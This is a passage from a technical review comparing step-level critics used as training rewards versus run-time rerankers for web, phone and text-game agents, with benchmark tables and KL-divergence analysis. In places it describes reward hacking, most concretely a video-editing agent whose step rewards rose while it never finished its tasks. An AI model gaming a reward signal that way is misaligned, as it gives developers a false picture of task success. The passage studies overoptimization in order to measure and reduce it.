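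| 8B, no further training | 25.6 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
| 8B, imitating successful runs | 31.8 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| 8B, rule-based step rewards | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| 8B, PRO-CUA | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

Training with the critic greatly improves on the untrained models on all three benchmarks, but its lead over rule-based rewards is less consistent. On WebVoyager, the lead is 7.7 and 9.4 points for the two models. On Mind2Web-Live, it is about five tasks for the smaller model and four for the larger, out of roughly 72. On Online-Mind2Web, the critic gave no clear advantage, since the smaller model did slightly worse with it than with rules and the larger one did slightly better.

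The training tasks probably explain part of this pattern. He and colleagues used synthetic tasks derived from WebVoyager, and they suggest that the gains are largest on that benchmark because its websites are closest to those in training. The full version of Online-Mind2Web covers 136 websites. What an agent learns from the critic's more detailed feedback on a few sites might not help it much on so many others.

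He and colleagues don't say how many WebVoyager tasks were left after they removed the blocked sites. If there were 400, the standard error of a difference between two methods would be about 3.4 points, so the lead over rules would be between two and three standard errors. This calculation leaves out the variation between training runs, which can be considerable in reinforcement learning. The similar result for both models makes the lead more credible.

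GPT-5 used the full record of actions and screenshots to judge which runs succeeded. Some of its verdicts will be wrong, and an agent trained to score well with one language model might learn behaviour that also scores well with another. Wan and colleagues list this and the rule's dependence on reference actions as limits on the comparison between the critic and rules.

### Better marks or more pages

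Unlike the rule-based method, PRO-CUA takes its rewards from a critic and also trains on pages from failed runs. To separate the effects of these two changes, He and colleagues ran another test on WebVoyager in which they trained the 4B model only on pages from successful runs and varied the source of the rewards.

| Source of rewards | Pages used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 27.5% |
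| Rule | Successful runs | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B as critic | Successful runs | 36.6% |
| GPT-5-mini as critic | Successful runs | 36.8% |
| PRO-CUA | Successful and failed runs | 42.4% |

PRO-CUA gained 14.9 points over the untrained model. The rule alone accounted for 7.2 of them. Replacing the rule with a critic added about two points, which could easily be chance. The score rose by nearly six more points when the failed runs were added.

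The critic therefore seems to help mainly because it can mark pages that have no known correct answer, and much less because its marks are better than the rule's. Even the six points are hard to interpret, because adding the failed runs also gave the agent more pages to learn from, and He and colleagues didn't train on an equal number of pages from successful runs. That comparison would have shown whether the agent learns something from failed runs that it doesn't learn from successful ones.

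Training with an outcome reward can use failed runs too, since GRPO on whole episodes makes the actions in failed attempts less probable. He and colleagues didn't train an agent this way, so they haven't shown that learning from failure requires a step critic. *OpenWebRL* reports much higher scores for a 4B agent trained on outcomes, 74.1% on WebVoyager and 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web. That agent started from a stronger version of the model, imitated 412 expert runs before the outcome training and used a different browser setup, so the gap doesn't show which reward is better.

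Outcome rewards work poorly on tasks that the agent almost never completes. If it succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight independent attempts will contain no success in 66% of cases. The agent can learn nothing from such groups, and *OpenWebRL* discards them. A step critic can still score better actions above worse ones within these attempts, which makes it most useful for a weak agent on difficult tasks.

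### Whether training really tolerates more noise

He and colleagues' main evidence for noise tolerance is that agents trained with two quite different critics finished only 0.2 points apart. GPT-5-mini was strict, giving an average mark of about 0.5 during training, while Qwen3-VL-4B was lenient and averaged above 0.7.

He and colleagues suggest that the stronger critic was pedantic and failed some reasonable exploratory actions. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it told the critic to fail any action with a strictly better alternative, and a stronger model will find more alternatives. An average mark also doesn't show how many individual marks were right. The two critics may have disagreed mostly about borderline actions.

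This result shows that training can tolerate a difference in strictness, but so can reranking, which depends only on the order of the scores. To find out which use tolerates more noise, one would have to take a critic that sometimes gets the order wrong and use it for both training and reranking, with the same starting agent. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix of the paper by He and colleagues includes this test. Their claim that training is more tolerant is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Chen and colleagues did test one critic in both uses, but on phones rather than the web.

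*OpenWebRL* also provides evidence that a small critic isn't always good enough. When an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B judged whole episodes, the reward rose during training, but the agent's real success rate fell far behind that of agents trained with better judges. An 8B model trained to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts worked about as well as GPT-4.1 itself. These results don't contradict He and colleagues, because judging an episode is different from judging a click. But He and colleagues trained for ten rounds, compared with 90 in the first stage of *OpenWebRL*, and some problems may only appear after more training.

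### Other agents trained on step scores

Several other teams trained agents on step scores in 2026, often in combination with an outcome reward. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested their method on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. They divided tasks into subgoals and trained a model to estimate, from 0 to 1, how far a run had progressed. The reward for each step is

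r′ = r + α[P(sₜ₊₁) − P(sₜ)]

where r is the outcome reward, P is the estimated progress and α sets the weight of the extra term. Without discounting, the extra rewards in an episode add up to α times the difference between the last estimate and the first. An agent can't collect more by going round in circles unless the circles raise the final estimate.

Wang and colleagues' 12-billion-parameter agent, based on Gemma 3, completed 43.0% of the tasks (71), compared with 30.9% (51) for the same model after imitation alone and 35.1% (58) with WebRL, an earlier method that rewards outcomes. When they removed only the progress model, success levelled off at about 35%. This is good evidence that step-level feedback can help in training, and it doesn't depend on GPT-5's verdicts. However, the progress model scores the situation before and after an action, so it has information that PRO-CUA's critic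 lacks.

Shang and colleagues also let the agent act first. Their critic divides a finished run into subgoals, then judges whether each action worked and whether it helped. They added these scores to an outcome reward and trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark that checks success with programs. On its Chrome tasks, the agent's average success rate over three test runs was 28.2% before training, 37.0% after training with outcome rewards alone, and 43.4% when step scores were added. The single-run percentages suggest a set of about 46 tasks, so with step scores the agent completed about three more tasks than with outcome rewards alone.

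Wan and colleagues had less encouraging results, with no consistent benefit from crediting individual steps. Their standard method adds the average of a run's step scores to its overall reward and gives every step in the run the same credit. When they gave each step credit for its own score, the success rates of two agents fell by 1.7 and 4.9 points on Chrome tasks. In the other two applications, the changes ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points. Each application had only 12 to 24 test tasks, so most of these differences could be noise.

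The choice of comparison group may matter here. PRO-CUA compares actions proposed for the same page, so a critic that scores every action on a page too high does little harm. Wan and colleagues compared steps from different pages. If their critic scores actions on search pages too high, for example, the agent may learn to spend more time searching. Shang and colleagues also compared steps across pages and still saw a gain, so the comparison group can't be the whole explanation.

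A more cautious option is to give the critic less influence. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpAgent*, combine an outcome judge with small penalties for wasted steps. Simple rules decide most cases. For example, a failed action gets a penalty, and an action that opens a new address doesn't. A model judges progress only when the rules don't decide the case, and its approval only spares the agent the penalty. The trained agent completed 38.1% of WebArena tasks in at least one of five attempts, which is a more lenient measure than the single-attempt rates above.

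In *CLIFT*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing both uses in a browser. They had Claude Opus 4.6 compare groups of complete runs and score each step. They also built a bank of yes/no questions about the agent's behaviour and kept those whose answers agreed with Claude's scores. In training, favourable answers add to the reward for a step. At run time, the same questions help choose between complete attempts at a task.

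On the nine applications of WebArena-Infinity, a newer set of simulated websites, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 agent had a success rate of 61.8% before training. Training with one score per run raised this to 64.7%, and training with a score for each step raised it to 72.6%. Part of the second gain may instead come from a change in how the method calculates advantages. Choosing among three attempts then raised the reported rate to 74.6%, although averaging the printed results for each application, weighted by its number of tasks, gives 73.5%.

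On WebArena-Infinity, training was clearly the larger source of improvement. But on the 300 live tasks of Online-Mind2Web, with no training on that benchmark, choosing among four attempts raised GPT-5.5's score from 49.7% to 61.0%. The team had adapted the questions to live websites and recalibrated them on sample runs. These results don't establish which use is better, because the agents and tasks differ and the agent chose among finished attempts instead of individual actions. Selection also had less room to help on WebArena-Infinity, because training had already fixed many of the agent's mistakes.

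## One critic tested in both uses

A fair comparison of the two uses needs the same critic and the same starting policy. Chen and colleagues met both conditions in their phone experiments with GUI-Shepherd. Training did better on one set of tasks and reranking on the other.

### The critic and its labels

The policy was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that receives a screenshot and outputs a tap, a swipe or text. The critic began as a copy of the same model.

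The critic's 52,000 human-labelled steps came in equal parts from AndroidWorld and AndroidControl. In AndroidWorld, agents worked through whole tasks, so those steps include some from the middle and end of long tasks. The AndroidControl steps are single actions on separate screens, from many more apps. The team discarded any example that an annotator marked "unsure".

GPT-4o then wrote an explanation for each human verdict, and the critic learned to give its reasons before its answer. The standard is strict. In one example from GPT-4o's instructions, a user wants to delete the contact John Smith, but the agent has opened John Appleseed and is about to confirm the deletion. Confirming counts as wrong because it completes an earlier mistake, even though it is the natural response to the dialog on the screen.

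### Results on AndroidWorld

For training, Chen and colleagues used PPO. In each round the agent attempted eight tasks, one per emulator, with at most 15 steps each. The critic then marked every step, and the reward was

rₜ = w_p · c(sₜ, aₜ) + w_f · f(aₜ)

where c is the critic's mark, f checks that the phone can parse the action, and the two weights set their relative importance. The value model also started from the critic's weights.

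For reranking, the critic chose among three actions that the original policy proposed at each step. A third agent instead trained with PPO on an outcome reward from AndroidWorld's own success check.

| Agent | Success rate | Tasks out of 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 32.8% | 38 |
| PPO with outcome reward | 37.0% | 43 |
| Reranking three candidates | 37.9% | 44 |
| PPO with critic reward | 40.5% | 47 |

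Training with the critic solved three more tasks than reranking with it. The standard error of a success rate p on N tasks is √(p(1 − p)/N), or about 4.5 percentage points for these agents. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 6.4 points, or seven tasks. If the two methods were equally good, a gap of three or more tasks in either direction would still occur about 70% of the time.

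That calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty, because both agents faced the same 116 tasks. Only the tasks that one agent completed and the other failed help show which is better. In the best case for PPO, its agent completed every task the reranking agent did, plus three more. But three coin flips all land the same way a quarter of the time, so even this wouldn't be good evidence that PPO is better.

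The nine-task gain over the starting policy is more believable, but how much more depends on how many tasks PPO gained and lost, which the totals don't show. If it gained nine and lost none, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If it gained 15 and lost six, the figure would be about 8%. The reranking result also varied slightly within the paper, from 44 completed tasks to 42 when a separate test of label quality used a critic trained on human labels.

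Each agent would need to be tested on about 24 times as many tasks for a true difference of 2.6 points to equal two standard errors. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs, and a second PPO run from the same starting point could easily solve a few more or fewer tasks.

### Results on recorded screens

AndroidControl, which tests single actions on recorded screens, has two versions. The harder one gives the model only the user's overall request, and the easier one adds an instruction for the current step. This time Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train the policy and five candidates for reranking. The table gives the percentage of steps on which the action's type matched the recording and the percentage on which the whole action did.

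| Use of the critic | Harder: type | Harder: whole action | Easier: type | Easier: whole action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 62.3 | 95.3 | 87.0 |
| GRPO reward | 79.6 | 64.5 | 95.9 | 87.6 |
| Reranking five candidates | 81.7 | 65.8 | 95.4 | 87.0 |

On the harder version, reranking raised action-type accuracy by 4.3 points and training raised it by 2.2, whereas on AndroidWorld training gained more. The 2.1-point gap would be one standard error with about 700 test steps and two with about 2,800. On the easier version, reranking added almost nothing, presumably because the policy already picked the right type of action 95% of the time.

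Most of reranking's gain on the harder version didn't require the critic. Chen and colleagues also had the policy rank three of its own proposals by the scores it assigned when generating them. That gave 80.8% on action type, against 81.1% when GUI-Shepherd ranked three. So 3.4 of the 3.7 points came from sampling several actions and keeping the one the policy scored as most likely. Chen and colleagues call the gain from the policy's own ranking minor and the critic's contribution substantially larger, which is hard to reconcile with a difference of 0.3 points.

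The policy's own ranking also beat the agent trained on the critic's rewards (80.8% against 79.6%). Reranking's advantage on AndroidControl therefore comes mostly from sampling more than once, which a trained agent could also do. The self-ranking test covered only AndroidControl, so it's unclear how many of the six extra tasks on AndroidWorld depended on the critic.

Adding candidates soon stopped helping. Accuracy on action type was 81.7% with five candidates, the same with eight, and 81.5% with 16.

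Training gained only about two points even when the reward was correct. In a further experiment on AndroidControl's validation set, Chen and colleagues replaced the critic with a reward that checked the action type and any typed text against the recorded answers. With this reward, GRPO raised action-type accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%. The critic's marks produced about 85% of that gain, raising accuracy to 79.3%, but took 375 training steps instead of 200. The critic's mistakes therefore can't have been what held training back on this test.

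### Why the order might reverse

There may be nothing to explain. If the AndroidWorld result is chance, reranking could be as good as training there or better.

If the reversal is real, the most obvious cause is the difference in training methods. On AndroidWorld the agent acted in a live emulator and saw where its mistakes led, so it could practise recovering from them. PPO could also credit an action for the steps that followed. On AndroidControl the agent trained with GRPO on isolated screens, so its actions did not affect what it saw next. GRPO also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy, while PPO had none.

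The AndroidWorld agent may also have trained on the test tasks, since Chen and colleagues don't mention splitting the 116 tasks into training and test sets. If it did, part of PPO's gain comes from familiarity with those tasks, an advantage that reranking could not have had. The critic had also seen AndroidWorld, but that helps both uses and mainly suggests that both would gain less on unfamiliar apps.

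Two other choices favoured training in ways that are hard to quantify. The value model started from the critic, so the PPO agent benefited from the human labels twice, in its rewards and in its value forecasts. The two uses also had different computing budgets. Training did its computation in advance, whereas the reranking agent needed three proposals and three written judgments at every step. A larger budget for reranking might not have helped much, because the gains levelled off early on AndroidControl.

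A developer who has both a critic and a trainable policy can use the critic to reward the policy in training and then to rerank the trained agent's proposals at run time. Chen and colleagues didn't try this combination.

### Training and reranking together

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, used a critic both to choose actions at run time and to reward them in training, in the text game ALFWorld. The agent does household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, by typing commands like "go to shelf 1". The test had 134 games unlike those in training, with at most 30 actions each. The policy and the critic were both versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

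The critic learned from the agent's own attempts, without human labels. Choudhury collected 10,000 attempts and repeated tasks so that many of them passed through the same situations. The target score for an action was the average outcome of all the attempts that included it at that point. If 20 attempts picked up the mug there and 12 of them went on to succeed, the target was 0.6, ignoring the discount for later rewards. This is what *AgentPRM* calls promise. (Choudhury's method is also named AgentPRM, but it's a different one.)

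Training used online DPO (direct preference optimization), in which the policy writes two responses to the same situation, the critic picks the better one, and the update makes that response more likely relative to the other. For reranking, the critic picked the best of 16 responses. The critic therefore had the same kind of task in both uses, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one on phones.

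Choudhury repeated the experiment with a second critic, which was trained without outcome rewards. It learned to tell the steps in 10,000 demonstrations by an expert agent from the policy's own steps. The table gives success rates after one round of training, with the number of games in brackets.

| Agent | Critic trained on outcomes | Critic trained on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 64.9% (87) | 64.9% (87) |
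| Reranked | 67.9% (91) | 69.0% (about 92) |
| Trained | 73.9% (99) | 82.8% (111) |
| Trained and reranked | 84.3% (113) | 88.0% (118) |

Training beat reranking with both critics. It led by eight games with the first, only about one standard error, and by nearly 14 points with the second, about 2.7 standard errors. The second result is much stronger evidence for training than any of the phone results, although that critic learned from an unusually good expert, which completed 91% of the games.

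Reranking with the first critic added four successful games before training and 14 afterwards. The larger gain is surprising, because a better policy should make fewer mistakes for the critic to correct. The untrained policy probably often produced 16 responses with nothing useful among them, and training gave the critic better actions to choose from. Choudhury similarly concludes that the policy's quality matters more than the number of candidates.

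The benefit shrank in later rounds, when the policy had few failures left to fix. Choudhury ran two more rounds, each with a new critic trained on the latest policy's attempts. The policy alone reached 115 games and then 118, and reranking added four each time.

In these experiments, the gain from training also depended heavily on the recipe. Choudhury kept the first critic and the starting policy and changed only the training situations, taking half of them from the expert's games. Success peaked at 82% instead of 73.9%. In another variant, the agent was prompted to explore different strategies during training, and success peaked at 84%, about what the first recipe achieved with training and reranking together. Peaks picked from a training curve somewhat overstate performance, but with the same critic and starting policy, the gain still ranged from nine to 19 points.

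Training was also less steady. In one run with a critic built from 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate dropped from 64% to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury attributes this to noise in the critic. Reranking improved the agent at every stage where the paper reports it, though only by a few games. In ALFWorld, then, reranking gave more reliable but smaller gains than training, which supports only half of the claim that critics give larger and more reliable gains in search.

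### The same labels for the agent and the critic

*RAG-Gym* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for agents that answer questions by searching a collection of texts. Each action is a search query or an answer. GPT-4o judged individual actions, and the team used process labels of this kind to train both the agent and a separate critic. Unlike in the phone and game experiments, the agent learned directly from the labels, without a critic in between.

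HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The untrained agent's F1 score, which measures the overlap in words between its answer and the correct one, was 44.91 out of 100. DPO on the labels raised the score to 55.22. As in ALFWorld, adding the critic at run time to choose among the trained agent's proposed actions raised it further, to 60.19.

The project page's comparison of critics probably includes a score for the untrained agent with the critic, though none is labelled that way. Choosing actions with the critic trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 56.84, and choosing them at random scored 42.83. The random score is close to the untrained agent's 44.91, which suggests that the comparison used that agent. If so, reranking and training worked about equally well, scoring 56.84 and 55.22. The exact-match scores in the comparison are all consistent with a set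 of 1,000 questions, and a gap of 1.6 points is within chance for a set of that size.

Xiong and colleagues also used their critic with GPT-4o-mini, and it helped there too.

### What exists for browsers

It is hard to find a browser experiment that uses one step critic both to choose actions and to reward the same policy. *AgentPRM* comes close, testing a critic on WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products where the agent has six turns to find and buy what the user asked for. The critic guides a beam search, which keeps several partial runs going at once. At each turn, the agent proposes several continuations of every run, the critic scores them, and the search keeps only the best.

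| Agent (Qwen2.5-3B, 100 WebShop tasks) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert runs | 46.0% |
| Imitating its own successful runs | 48.0% |
| Beam search, 2 runs kept, 2 continuations each | 61.0% |
| Beam search, 4 runs kept, 4 continuations each | 72.5% |
| Beam search, 8 runs kept, 8 continuations each | 76.0% |

The 28-point gain over the better of the two trained agents is far too large to be due to chance. But neither agent learned from the critic, so the table compares searching with a critic to training without one. The largest search also involves up to 64 continuations per turn, compared with a single action for the trained agents.

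The paper uses the critic as a reward for PPO only in two text-based games, BabyAI (a grid world with keys and doors) and TextCraft (crafting items from Minecraft recipes). In both, the agent improved more steadily with this critic than with the alternatives. The paper reports these results only as training curves, without final scores to compare with the beam search results for the same games.

*AgentPRM* trains its critic on progress as well as promise, an idea used earlier in mathematical reasoning. It cites *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur and others, 2024) for the concern that a critic trained only on promise leads to too much exploitation and too little exploration. Choudhury tested a related idea by training one critic to predict an action's value and another only to rank actions against each other. Agents trained with the two critics did about equally well, though the ranking critic had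 much less data because it could learn only from situations that several attempts had reached.

Browser teams rarely test both uses, for practical reasons. Those who rerank often use GPT-4o, whose weights they can't update. Those who train may have a critic that works only after a run is finished. Shang and colleagues, for example, started from the same UI-TARS model as the phone study, but their critic scores finished runs, so it can't help choose the next click. *CLIFT* tested both uses in a browser, but at run time it chose between complete attempts rather than single actions.

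PRO-CUA already has the parts for a direct test, an open policy and a critic that judges actions before the agent takes them.

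## How far each use moves the agent's behaviour

Until someone runs that test, mathematics and experiments on chatbots offer another way to compare the two uses. Every critic overrates some actions, and a procedure that pushes the agent harder towards high scores will find more of these actions. Researchers usually measure the strength of this push, called optimization pressure, by the KL divergence from the starting policy. A short calculation gives an upper limit on the divergence for reranking, but researchers have to measure it for training.

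### The limit for one choice

Suppose the policy could propose a huge number of different actions on a page, each of them unlikely, and the critic gives no two the same score. For any action, let u be the share of the policy's proposals that score lower. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1. The best of n samples falls below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence between the two distributions is

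KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.43 nats for three candidates, as in Chen and colleagues' AndroidWorld test, 0.81 for five, and 1.84 for the 16 that Choudhury used in ALFWorld. Because of the logarithm, even 1,000 candidates would give only 5.9. The formula doesn't include the critic's accuracy, so a critic that ranks every action in exactly the wrong order moves the agent as far as a perfect one.

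*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound and that the true figure can be much lower. If the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, always taking the better one moves it by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. No number of candidates can move it further, but the formula gives 1.84 for 16 candidates and keeps growing as more are added. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that the bound also holds for critics that give several actions the same score.

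Only a few actions make sense on most web pages, so they are often closer to the two-action case. Some agents, however, sample more actions than the critic sees. Kim and colleagues sampled 20 actions and passed the five most frequent to the critic. The limit for 20 candidates, about 2.05 nats, still applies to that procedure because filtering by frequency also changes which actions the agent takes.

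### Choosing at every step

An agent that reranks makes a new choice on every page, and the divergences add up. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the website's responses. The website responds to a click in the same way whether or not a critic chose it, so the responses cancel when one divides the two agents' probabilities. That leaves the chain rule:

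KL(whole episode) = Σₜ E[KL at step t]

where the average E is over the pages that the reranking agent reaches. Beirami and colleagues proved the matching bound for a language model that picks the best of n continuations, block by block. The total is at most the expected number of blocks times the limit for one choice.

If a web agent reranks five candidates at each of 20 steps, its behaviour moves by at most 20 × 0.81, or 16.2 nats. If it completes five episodes and keeps the best one, its behaviour moves by at most 0.81 nats. It would have to choose among about 29 million episodes to raise that limit to 16.2 nats, while reranking at each step takes 100 proposals.

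The same difference makes step-by-step choice powerful. Suppose each proposed action has a 50% chance of being good, whatever came before. Most 20-step episodes will contain about ten good actions, and the best of five episodes will typically contain 12 or 13. Choosing the best of five actions at each step gives about 19. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that, in a simplified model of this kind, the number of whole sequences needed for a given improvement grows exponentially with their length. Web tasks don't fit the model exactly, since a bad click can affect every later page, but the advantage of choosing at every step doesn't depend on an exact fit.

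Run-time use can therefore put a lot of pressure on a critic. Actual divergences will often be well below 16.2 nats, because a confident policy leaves little to change. If the policy already picks the action the critic scores highest 90% of the time on every page, always picking that action gives a divergence of 0.105 nats per step, or 2.1 nats over the episode. The pressure is greatest in long episodes where the policy is uncertain, which is also when an agent most needs help.

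### Measuring both uses on chatbots

The classic comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning comes from a chatbot experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how real quality changes as a procedure keeps raising a reward model's score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a separate reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward.

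Gao and colleagues had the gold model compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and used 100,000 such comparisons to train and test smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a chatbot's responses against a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and checked the gold score along the way. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization.

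Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the improvement over the starting policy. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller β.

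The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly, returning to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

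Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n to produce the same gain, or the same harm from over-optimisation. The divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n for best-of-n, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps for PPO. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. PPO at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n for the same proxy score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

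So the experiment doesn't show that training is worse, and if anything, the higher peak favours training. It is also weak evidence about reranking individual actions, because the chatbots gave a single response to each prompt and the reward model scored it as a whole. The best-of-n test with 60,000 candidates reached 10 nats, less than the 16.2 that five candidates per step could in principle produce over a 20-step browser task.

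### Why KL can't rank the two uses

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor way to compare the pressure from different methods. Some changes in behaviour increase KL without affecting the task. Suppose an agent starts by filtering by price half the time and sorting by price the other half, and training teaches it always to filter first. That is a shift of 0.69 nats on that page, and the agent still finds the same camera. But raising the probability of clicking "Buy now" too early from 0.1% to 5% is a shift of only 0.15 nats, which is less than choosing between two candidates could produce.

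*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on how much the average score can rise for a given KL. For scores between 0 and 1, this is √(KL/2), or 0.64 at 0.81 nats. The limit applies to any method, but a method can have the same KL and gain much less, or nothing.

Later experiments found the same pattern with other models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up with open models and added a version in which 25% of the training labels were wrong. Their best-of-n test used up to 12,500 candidates, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, while most of their PPO runs stayed below 150 nats. They calculated KL differently for the two methods, so the ratio between the two figures means little. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) still describes PPO's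 KL as much higher than that of best-of-n.

This gap isn't a necessary result of training on a reward. For a fixed KL budget, the policy with the highest average score has the form

π*(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) · exp(r(x, a)/λ)

where π₀ is the starting policy, r is the score and λ controls how far the policy moves. Mroueh shows that best-of-n gets close to this optimum when n is large and the scores have fixed upper and lower limits. An ideal training run would therefore behave much like best-of-n. PPO reaches its final policy through many small updates, and it probably picks up changes on the way that have little to do with the reward.

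Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that reranking can overoptimize even though it never changes the policy. They compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. In reranking, the candidate with the highest score is often one that the critic overrates. They prove, under idealized conditions, that as the number of candidates grows, real quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, but it cannot change direction more than once.

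Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model can get worse once n passes some threshold. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with the number of candidates and then declined. The phone results on AndroidControl showed no decline with up to 16 candidates. Most web experiments use only five candidates per step, but the number of steps also matters.

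Some remedies for overoptimization work better for reranking than for training. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models instead of one and scored each response either by the lowest of the five scores or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n reranking, neither method showed any overoptimization. With PPO training, both methods reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a single reward model, PPO needed a penalty 20 times as large, and performance suffered. This suggests that their PPO runs put more optimization pressure on the reward model than best-of-n did, at least over 3,000 training steps.

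Reranking changes the agent's behaviour less if it picks among the candidates at random, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. Aminian and colleagues found that this reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

### Fixed proposals and changing ones

The clearest structural difference between the two uses is that training changes the actions the policy proposes, while reranking only chooses among them. This limits the effect of any single critic error in reranking. If the policy proposes an action 0.1% of the time, that action appears among five samples at most 0.5% of the time, so reranking can't make it more than five times as likely on that page, however badly the critic overrates it. These factors multiply over an episode, so an unusual sequence of actions can still become much more likely, but each action in it is one the original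 policy might have proposed on that page.

Training has no such limit. At first the agent rarely samples the overrated action, perhaps in 0.1% of its proposals. Each time it does, the update makes the action more probable, and the next round starts from the changed policy. If 30 updates each multiplied the probability by 1.2, it would reach about 24%. The agent may also start doing the same thing on similar pages that weren't in training.

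As the agent's proposals change, the critic has to score behaviour that was absent from its training data. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason their gold scores eventually fell. In their example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better will keep rewarding length well past the point where more text helps. A web critic could make the same mistake with filters. In human recordings, people set a filter once and move on, so setting one almost always counts as progress. An agent that learns to set five filters in a row produces a history unlike any of those recordings, and the critic may still score every click as progress.

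By changing the agent's choices, for better or worse, reranking can also take it to pages it would rarely have reached on its own, but this effect ends with the episode.

One answer is to keep retraining the critic on the agent's latest behaviour, as Choudhury did in ALFWorld. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the gain. If a trainer divides the same total distance d into k equal rounds and gets a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by βd ln k. They didn't test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. A critic that depends on human labels would also need new labels for every round.

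A critic that chooses among a fixed model's proposals can select only actions the model already proposes, whether good or bad. Huang and colleagues show that no way of choosing among a model's samples can reliably do well if the model rarely produces good ones and the reward model is imperfect. Their lower bound on the shortfall grows as good samples become rarer and the reward model becomes less accurate. Training can make a rare good action common, which may explain its larger gains.

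But training can also narrow the range of actions the agent proposes. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses the problem that choosing among many samples can work less well after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Its method trains directly for the best result in a group instead of the average. In ALFWorld, reranking with the first critic helped more after one round of training than before it, so narrowing doesn't always outweigh the improvement in individual proposals. A developer who plans to use a critic both in training and at run time should check that the trained agent still proposes meaningfully different actions.

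### What each use reads from the scores

To rerank, an agent needs only the order of the candidate actions on the current page, and it never compares scores across pages.

Reinforcement learning can depend on much more than how the critic ranks actions. In the simplest design, the agent's reward for an episode is the sum of its step scores. Suppose useful actions score 0.9 and idle ones, such as scrolling up and down, score 0.6. An agent that finishes the task in eight steps earns 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, while one that idles for 30 steps earns 30 × 0.6 = 18. The critic ranks the actions correctly on every page, so it would work well for reranking, but training on the sum of its scores would reward the agent for wasting time.

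A constant error has the same effect. Adding 0.2 to every score doesn't change the order in reranking, but in training it adds 6 to the idle episode's total reward and only 1.6 to the useful one's.

Agents can learn to collect step rewards without completing the task. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), for example, a video-editing agent's step rewards kept rising late in training, even though the agent often gathered evidence and never finished the job.

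Some obvious fixes only partly solve the problem. A limit of 15 steps, as in Chen and colleagues' phone training, would cut the idle episode's total to 9, which is still more than the useful episode's 7.2. Adding 1 for a completed task doesn't close the gap either. If later rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the idle episode still earns more, 5.7 against 5.1. With a factor of 0.8, the useful episode earns more, 3.7 against 3.0, but a reward for success at the 20th step then counts for only about 1% of its full value on the first page, which is a serious drawback on long tasks.

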